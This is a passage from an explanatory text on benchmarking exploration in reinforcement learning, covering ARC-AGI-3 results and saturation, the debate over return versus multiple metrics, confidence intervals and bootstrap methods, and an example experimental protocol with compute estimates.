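These results don't show how the same harness would do on unfamiliar games. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 on its own and 97.1 per cent with one of these harnesses, but in bp35 it scored 0 with or without the harness. Rodionov claims only that the public set is saturated, and he warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games.

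The foundation's competition is a stricter test of specialised harnesses, because entries run on hidden games without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, which is not based on the 25 public games. The entry ran a compressed open model on one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agent tested ideas with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and discarded hypotheses. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices. So some of what a specialised harness adds carries over to hidden games.

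### A benchmark saturated within six months

Laboratories that developed models after March 2026 could train them on similar games, so the format may be familiar even when the individual games are new. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5 but notes that this doesn't show Anthropic trained on the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, so its lead on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect training on that kind of game.

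Other evidence suggests that the newest models' abilities extend beyond ARC-AGI-3's format. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which a player can lose a life for a wrong answer. With a basic harness, it won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort. At medium effort it won only 11 and lost 96 lives, compared with 19 wins and 34 lives lost in *Schema*'s harness. Counting lives lost helps identify reckless experiments, which an action count doesn't distinguish from other moves.

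ARC-AGI-3 was still informative on its way to saturation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The low score surprised OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI investigated and found the problem with the model's memory. The benchmark also still separates weaker systems. The *Results* page lists an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Grok 4.7 at 61.4 and 10.05 per cent.

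The cap on level scores now hides most of the remaining differences between the strongest systems. An agent gets the maximum level score once it uses about 13 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, so agents that need 50 per cent and 80 per cent as many actions as people can both score 100. Raw action counts would still separate the strongest systems, as would the Standard harness, where the best score is 81.2 per cent. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with a focus on inventing new ideas.

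## Combining the criteria in one benchmark

Different agents can rank first on final return, steps to threshold, coverage and entropy, so benchmark designers have to decide which measures to report and whether to merge them into one score. One answer is that return alone is enough.

### The case for return alone

A reinforcement-learning agent is meant to maximise return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces this view to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward received over time. If this hypothesis is right, the agent with the higher expected return has done better by definition.

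A single score also ranks all methods, which helps a reader who has to choose between one that leads on return and another that leads on coverage.

Visiting more states isn't valuable in itself either. An agent that finds the reward early hasn't explored badly just because it left other states unvisited. In the experiments of Joseph and colleagues, E3B spread its visits more evenly than almost any other method but was among the least successful. If extra visits are useful, they should eventually raise the return on some task.

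A defender of return can also argue that much of the trouble with Montezuma's Revenge scores comes from how researchers tuned and compared their methods, and that coverage figures gathered in the same way would mislead too. They can also point out that even a reward-free test ends with a comparison of returns.

The philosophical objections to the reward hypothesis are fairly narrow. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward excludes goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that this is the best general approach. The dispute matters more when an engineer can't say how many seconds of delay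 are worth one collision than in a maze where everyone agrees that the goal is to reach the exit.

### Three agents and one robot arm

In practice, return often can't explain a result. Nkhumise's doctoral thesis, *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists questions that a robotics engineer would ask but couldn't answer from return alone: whether the motion was smooth, whether the same settings would work on a related task, and whether the agent found a good policy through effective exploration or by accident.

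Nkhumise compared three standard algorithms for continuous control, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, on a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm must move its gripper to a randomly placed ball. The reward is −1 at every step until the gripper reaches the ball and 0 while it is there. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, and all three also learned from targets the arm reached by accident.

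| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | TD3 | SAC | DDPG |
| Smoothness of motion | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |
| Reliability | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |
| Insensitivity to settings | SAC | DDPG | TD3 |
| ESL (directness of the policy's path) | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |
| OMR (share of movement toward the final policy) | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |

TD3 narrowly wins on return, but its arm often quivered and its performance depended far more on careful tuning. Sensitivity to tuning is measured as the score lost when several versions of the task share one group of settings instead of each having its own. This loss was about 0.030 for TD3 and 0.002 for SAC. An engineer would probably choose SAC despite TD3's higher return.

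The thesis's earlier study of simpler arms supports the same conclusion. SAC and DDPG usually reached similar final returns, but DDPG was about three times as sensitive to its settings. SAC was also more reliable in 17 of 25 comparisons, though only six of the differences were statistically significant, and two of those favoured DDPG.

The robot-arm study is less conclusive than its table suggests. The learning curves come from six runs per algorithm and the exploration measures from five. Smoothness was judged by watching the arm. The optimal policy was unknown, so Nkhumise calculated ESL and OMR from each algorithm's own final policy, which can make an algorithm look better than it is if it settles early on a mediocre policy.

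Nkhumise then applied a sign test, which counts the measures on which one algorithm beats another. SAC beat TD3 on five of six measures (p = 0.11) and DDPG on all six (p ≈ 0.016). No result could have met Nkhumise's threshold of 0.01, because the probability of winning on all six measures by chance is 1/64. The test also treats the measures as independent, although ESL and OMR both describe the same path.

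A defender of return could argue that if smooth motion matters, the reward should include it. Nkhumise and colleagues did something similar in their own arm tasks, where the dense reward subtracts the squared distance to the target and the squared size of the action, each with a weight of 1. Someone still has to decide how much smoothness is worth, but they do so beforehand, so the agent can take it into account during training.

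The two sides therefore agree on more than it seems, and differ mainly on whether a benchmark should only rank agents or also help explain their results. Someone choosing an agent for a known job needs one ranking, and return under a well-designed reward provides it. But return can be zero both when an agent fails to find the reward and when it fails to learn from it, and someone studying exploration wants to know which happened.

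### How extra scores can mislead

With several scores, researchers can emphasise whichever one favours their method. If two methods are equally good and chance alone decides which one leads on each of six independent measures, both will lead on at least one measure 97 per cent of the time. Both teams can therefore nearly always report a success.

Merging the scores makes the ranking depend on the weights. For example, method A succeeds in 90 per cent of runs on mazes and 40 per cent on puzzles, while method B succeeds in 60 and 80 per cent. With equal weights, B wins 70 to 65. If mazes count for 60 per cent of the total, A wins 70 to 68.

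The reliability ranking in the robot-arm study has the same problem. It combines five measures, such as how much performance varies between runs and how far it can drop within a single run. SAC came first on three measures and last on two, while TD3 came first on two, second on two and last on one. Both have an average rank of 1.8, so SAC's overall lead depends on counting first places.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a more drastic example from a comparison of eight algorithms on 14 small tasks. They tried two ways to put scores from different tasks on a common scale. A *performance ratio* divides an algorithm's score by that of a baseline algorithm, after subtracting the lowest possible score from both. A *performance percentile* is the share of the baseline's runs that the algorithm beats. An algorithm that always scores 1 per cent more than a perfectly consistent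 baseline has a ratio of 1.01 but beats every baseline run. The algorithm Q-Parl2 came second of the eight by percentiles and last by ratios.

One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to treat the choice as a game in which one player picks algorithms and an opponent picks the weights that make those algorithms score lowest. In the example with A and B, the opponent would give mazes a weight of 57 per cent, at which both methods score 69 and the weighting favours neither. But these weights depend on which algorithms are compared, and they make the result less certain. With 100 runs per algorithm and task, Jordan and colleagues' intervals averaged 0.18 in width with game-based weights and 0.15 with equal ones, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

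Researchers may also score a method by the quantity it maximises. APT's bonus approximates entropy, so its high entropy shows that the bonus works as designed but not that the agent explores usefully. The tests of SUN by Yang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. ESL could also become less useful as a measure if agents are trained to minimise it, as Nkhumise suggests, because an agent could get an excellent ESL just by changing its policy as little as possible.

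Reporting every score separately avoids having to choose weights and lets readers apply their own priorities, but a paper can still put its best score in the title.

*Dominance* is a stricter standard, which one method meets against another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. No choice of weights can then reverse the order. SAC dominates DDPG on the six measures in the table, but neither SAC nor TD3 dominates the other. Dominance depends on how finely one divides the criteria. DDPG beat SAC on two of the five reliability measures, so SAC would no longer dominate it if these counted separately. Adding criteria also makes dominance rarer. If two methods are equally good and the six measures are independent, the chance that one method leads on all six is 1 in 32.

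The simplest protection is to fix the criteria before running the experiment. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, specifies one primary measure for each task. This prevents researchers from switching to a more favourable measure later, although the chosen measure may still be a poor one. For an exploration benchmark, it makes sense to fix one primary measure for the ranking and use the others to explain the result.

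### Runs that either find the reward or don't

In a hard-exploration task, a run typically ends with a high score or nothing, so the average score mainly reflects how many runs succeeded. With few runs, that number is largely luck. Suppose method A finds the reward in 30 per cent of runs and method B in 60 per cent. With five runs each, A does at least as well as B about 25 per cent of the time. This falls to 12 per cent with ten runs each and about 3 per cent with twenty.

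A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true average or success rate. The method used to calculate a 95 per cent interval captures the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The usual textbook formula is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N runs. If one of five runs succeeds, this formula gives an interval from −19 to 59 per cent, even though a success rate cannot be negative.

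The *Wilson interval* suits success rates better and gives 4 to 62 per cent in this case. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a new training run reaches the second phase of a task. If all N runs succeed, the lower end of the interval is N/(N + 1.96²).

| Runs | Interval if all succeed | Interval if all fail |
|---|---|---|
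| 3 | 44–100% | 0–56% |
| 5 | 57–100% | 0–43% |
| 10 | 72–100% | 0–28% |
| 20 | 84–100% | 0–16% |
| 50 | 93–100% | 0–7% |

A method that fails five times out of five could therefore still succeed in 43 per cent of future runs.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. On average, the 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two runs, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. Runs beyond the fifth narrowed it only a little. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30 per cent after 20 runs because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

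Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs. *PowerZooJax* trains each agent with five seeds and tests it for 10 to 50 episodes per seed. Its significance test compares results paired by seed and episode, which could make 250 pairs from only five training runs. The episodes show how well those five trained agents perform, but give little information about whether a sixth run would succeed.

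### Intervals and performance profiles across tasks

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, so researchers can pool evidence across them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Published papers mostly used three to five runs and compared the median score across games. They found that these medians varied so much that a reliable comparison would need 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm, DER, may well be better than another, OTR, although its published scores were lower.

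They recommend *stratified bootstrap* intervals, which researchers calculate as follows:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random from the N actual runs, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the overall score from this new collection.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

This uses the variation across all tasks and runs, but the draws can contain only outcomes that occurred. If a method failed in all five runs on a task, every draw for that task is five failures, and the interval for that task alone has zero width. The Wilson interval for the same five runs is 0 to 43 per cent.

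Agarwal and colleagues also recommend *performance profiles*, which show the whole distribution of scores. For M tasks with N runs each, the height of the profile at a score τ is

F(τ) = number of runs that score above τ / (M × N)

Suppose method P scores 0.5 in every run, while method Q scores 1 in half its runs and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.5. P's profile stays at 100 per cent up to a score of 0.5 and then drops to zero, while Q's stays at 50 per cent up to 1. If one method's profile is never below another's and is above it at some scores, that method is better whatever minimum score the user requires. Agarwal and colleagues found this rare in benchmarks with many tasks. In full-length Atari experiments, for instance, IQN seemed to do better than Rainbow at scores above twice the human level and worse at scores below it.

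For a summary number, they prefer the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It is more stable than the median and less sensitive than the mean to an enormous score in one game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice.

However, the interquartile mean is a poor choice for hard exploration. Suppose a method scores 1 when it finds the reward and 0 when it doesn't. If it succeeds in 20 per cent of runs, its interquartile mean is 0, because all its successes fall in the discarded top quarter. If it succeeds in 80 per cent, it gets 1, the same as a method that always succeeds. The ordinary mean gives 0.2 and 0.8, which are the actual success rates. Nkhumise found a related problem in the robot-arm study. TD3's performance collapsed in one run and then recovered, but TD3 still ranked safest on the measure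 of long-term risk because that measure used medians.

### Whether rigorous benchmarking is affordable

Jordan and colleagues argue that better statistics won't fix benchmarking, because reliable rankings require too much computation. They ran each of their eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each task, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and checked how often the bootstrap intervals failed to contain the true values.

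They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. With game-based weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless one algorithm was clearly better everywhere. Many influential papers used one to five runs.

Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that bootstrap intervals worked well with as few as ten runs. The two results don't directly conflict. Agarwal and colleagues tested intervals for the median and interquartile mean of one algorithm across 26 games. Jordan and colleagues used the ordinary mean, scaled each score by those of the other algorithms, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct simultaneously.

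The number of runs needed also depends on how much the algorithms differ in performance. Jordan and colleagues needed the most runs when they compared algorithms of similar quality. On a large Deep Sea grid, one method may solve the task in every run while another never does, and ten runs of each are enough to tell them apart. Their argument is therefore strongest against rankings of algorithms that perform similarly, which make up a large part of what researchers publish.

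Jordan and colleagues also object that a benchmark can show which algorithm did well but not why, however many runs are done. They surveyed 144 empirical papers on reinforcement learning from NeurIPS 2022, a leading conference, and found benchmark comparisons in 91 per cent of them. Only 35 per cent included *scientific testing*, their term for experiments designed to find out how an algorithm works.

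They demonstrate the idea with exploration methods in a small world of four rooms. A reward of 5 lies ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 lies 17 steps away, and a third of all moves go in an unintended direction. One method adds a count-based bonus with weight β. Another starts episodes in states the agent has rarely visited. They tested three explanations, with 100 runs for each condition:

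- **A larger bonus makes visits more even.** It did, especially early in training. If β was too small, the agent tended to settle for the nearby reward, and at 5 it practically ignored the rewards until the bonus had faded.
- **Restarts help the agent spend time far from the start.** Agents with restarts spent more time in the farthest room at every level of randomness and both values of β tested.
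- **Exploration improves the policy everywhere and not only along the usual route.** Restarts improved it over more of the world than the bonus alone. But no method came close to the best possible values, perhaps because the learning rate never fell.

Entropy and time in the far room are useful here because each tests a specific claim about how a method works. Neither is a goal in itself, so nobody has to decide how much entropy is worth one point of return. Return or success can determine the ranking while the other measures test the explanation for it, which largely settles the dispute over whether return should be the only score.

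Such experiments can take a lot of compute. These also used 100 runs per condition, which was feasible because the world is tiny. For a large task that researchers can run only once, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing training, briefly switching to a different exploration method, measuring the effect and then restoring the earlier state.

### Simple families or unfamiliar tasks

Explanations are easiest to test in families of simple tasks that differ in one known respect. Nkhumise and colleagues argue that most benchmarks, unlike their own set of robot-arm tasks, contain varied tasks that aren't structurally related, so a difference in results can have many causes. Conserva and colleagues want benchmark software to let experimenters change one property of a task, such as grid size, without changing the rest. They say neither bsuite nor BRIDGE allows this.

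The weakness of such families is that researchers soon get to know them, as they have Deep Sea, and can tune their methods to them. Nkhumise also objects that nobody has shown how reliably bsuite's tasks isolate the abilities they are meant to test.

Unfamiliar tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games are much harder to prepare for specifically, but if an agent fails at one, the cause is harder to find. Hand-made games are also expensive to replace once models have mastered them.

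The better choice depends partly on the agent. An agent trained from scratch starts with no information about any task, so the main risk is that its designers have tuned it to tasks they know. Keeping some families out of the tuning phase reduces that risk. A language model may have been trained on text about Deep Sea or on similar games, so a high score can reflect prior knowledge instead of exploration. Unfamiliar rules are therefore more important than a range of sizes when testing language models. A benchmark for them could still offer each hidden game with several action limits or noise levels to produce a partial scaling curve.

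### An example protocol

The following illustrative protocol compares five exploration methods for agents trained from scratch: epsilon-greedy, pseudo-counts, RND, E3B and ensemble disagreement. All five use the same learning algorithm, network and budget of 1 million steps, and none may load saved states.

| Task family | What grows with size | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Costly path | steps without a mistake | accept small losses on the way to a prize |
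| Locked rooms | number of rooms | search a new layout in every episode |
| Corridors | number of corridors | avoid repeating searches from earlier episodes |
| Switches | number of switches | try new combinations in a familiar place |
| Decoy | distance to the larger reward | give up a small, certain reward |
| Steep hill | height of the hill | build up momentum, as in Mountain Car |

Each family has five sizes. Pilot runs should confirm that ordinary random exploration solves the smallest and fails on the largest, and a search program should confirm that every size has a solution.

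Each task also has three noise levels. One otherwise useless action switches on a display, which shows nothing at the lowest level, one of four random symbols at the middle level, and a new random picture every time at the highest. The display never affects the reward, so the best possible return is the same at all three levels.

Researchers choose each method's settings on two further families that aren't part of the test, then keep those settings fixed. Every method, including epsilon-greedy, gets the same number of candidate settings, because unequal tuning can decide which method wins. In *CRAX*, changing one general setting of the learning algorithm raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

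The researchers fix the following measures before the first test run:

- **Success rate (primary):** the share of runs whose final policy earns at least 90 per cent of the best possible return, averaged over the last few checkpoints with exploration switched off.
- **Steps to first reward**, with a separate count of runs that never find it.
- **Coverage** of features named in advance, such as room, keys and switch positions.
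- **Return during training**, for users who care about losses while the agent learns.
- **Computing time.**

Only the success rate determines the ranking, and every family has equal weight. The other measures help explain the ranking. For example, if most of RND's failed runs on locked rooms reached the prize at some point, the problem is mainly in learning rather than in finding the prize. This information comes from the logs of the same runs, so collecting it takes almost no extra work.

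With ten seeds, the full experiment requires

6 families × 5 sizes × 3 noise levels × 10 seeds × 5 methods = 4,500 runs

If each run stays within bsuite's limit of 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, the 4,500 runs take up to 2,250 hours, or less than a day on 100 processors. The same number of full-length Atari runs would be impractical for most groups. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor, or about four days per run. At that rate, 4,500 runs would take roughly 49 years on one graphics processor.

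Tuning adds another 800 runs, because each of the five methods is tested with eight candidate settings on two families at two sizes with five seeds.

Ten seeds are too few to rank methods on a single version of a task. If five of ten runs succeed, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 24 to 76 per cent. But each method has 900 runs in total, enough to estimate its average success rate on these tasks to within about 3 percentage points. That precision applies only to the six chosen families, and six families are little evidence of whether the ranking would hold for other kinds of task. Using 100 seeds, as Jordan and colleagues recommend, would increase the experiment to 45,000 runs.

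The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to test noise at only one size. Each family then needs 7 versions instead of 15 (five noise-free versions and two noisy versions of the middle size), which cuts the total to 2,100 runs. But the experiment could no longer show whether noise does more harm in larger tasks.

Researchers could also start with five seeds and add five more only where some runs succeed and others fail. If that happens in a third of cases, the total falls to 1,400. But a method with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so its occasional successes would go unnoticed. A safer rule is to stop after five seeds only if the next smaller and next larger sizes give the same unanimous result.

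Cutting the number of sizes from five to three would also save 40 per cent of the original runs, but it would leave too few points to distinguish exponential from slower growth reliably. Removing a family would save 750 runs and is probably the worst cut, because there are only six families with which to test how well the ranking generalises.
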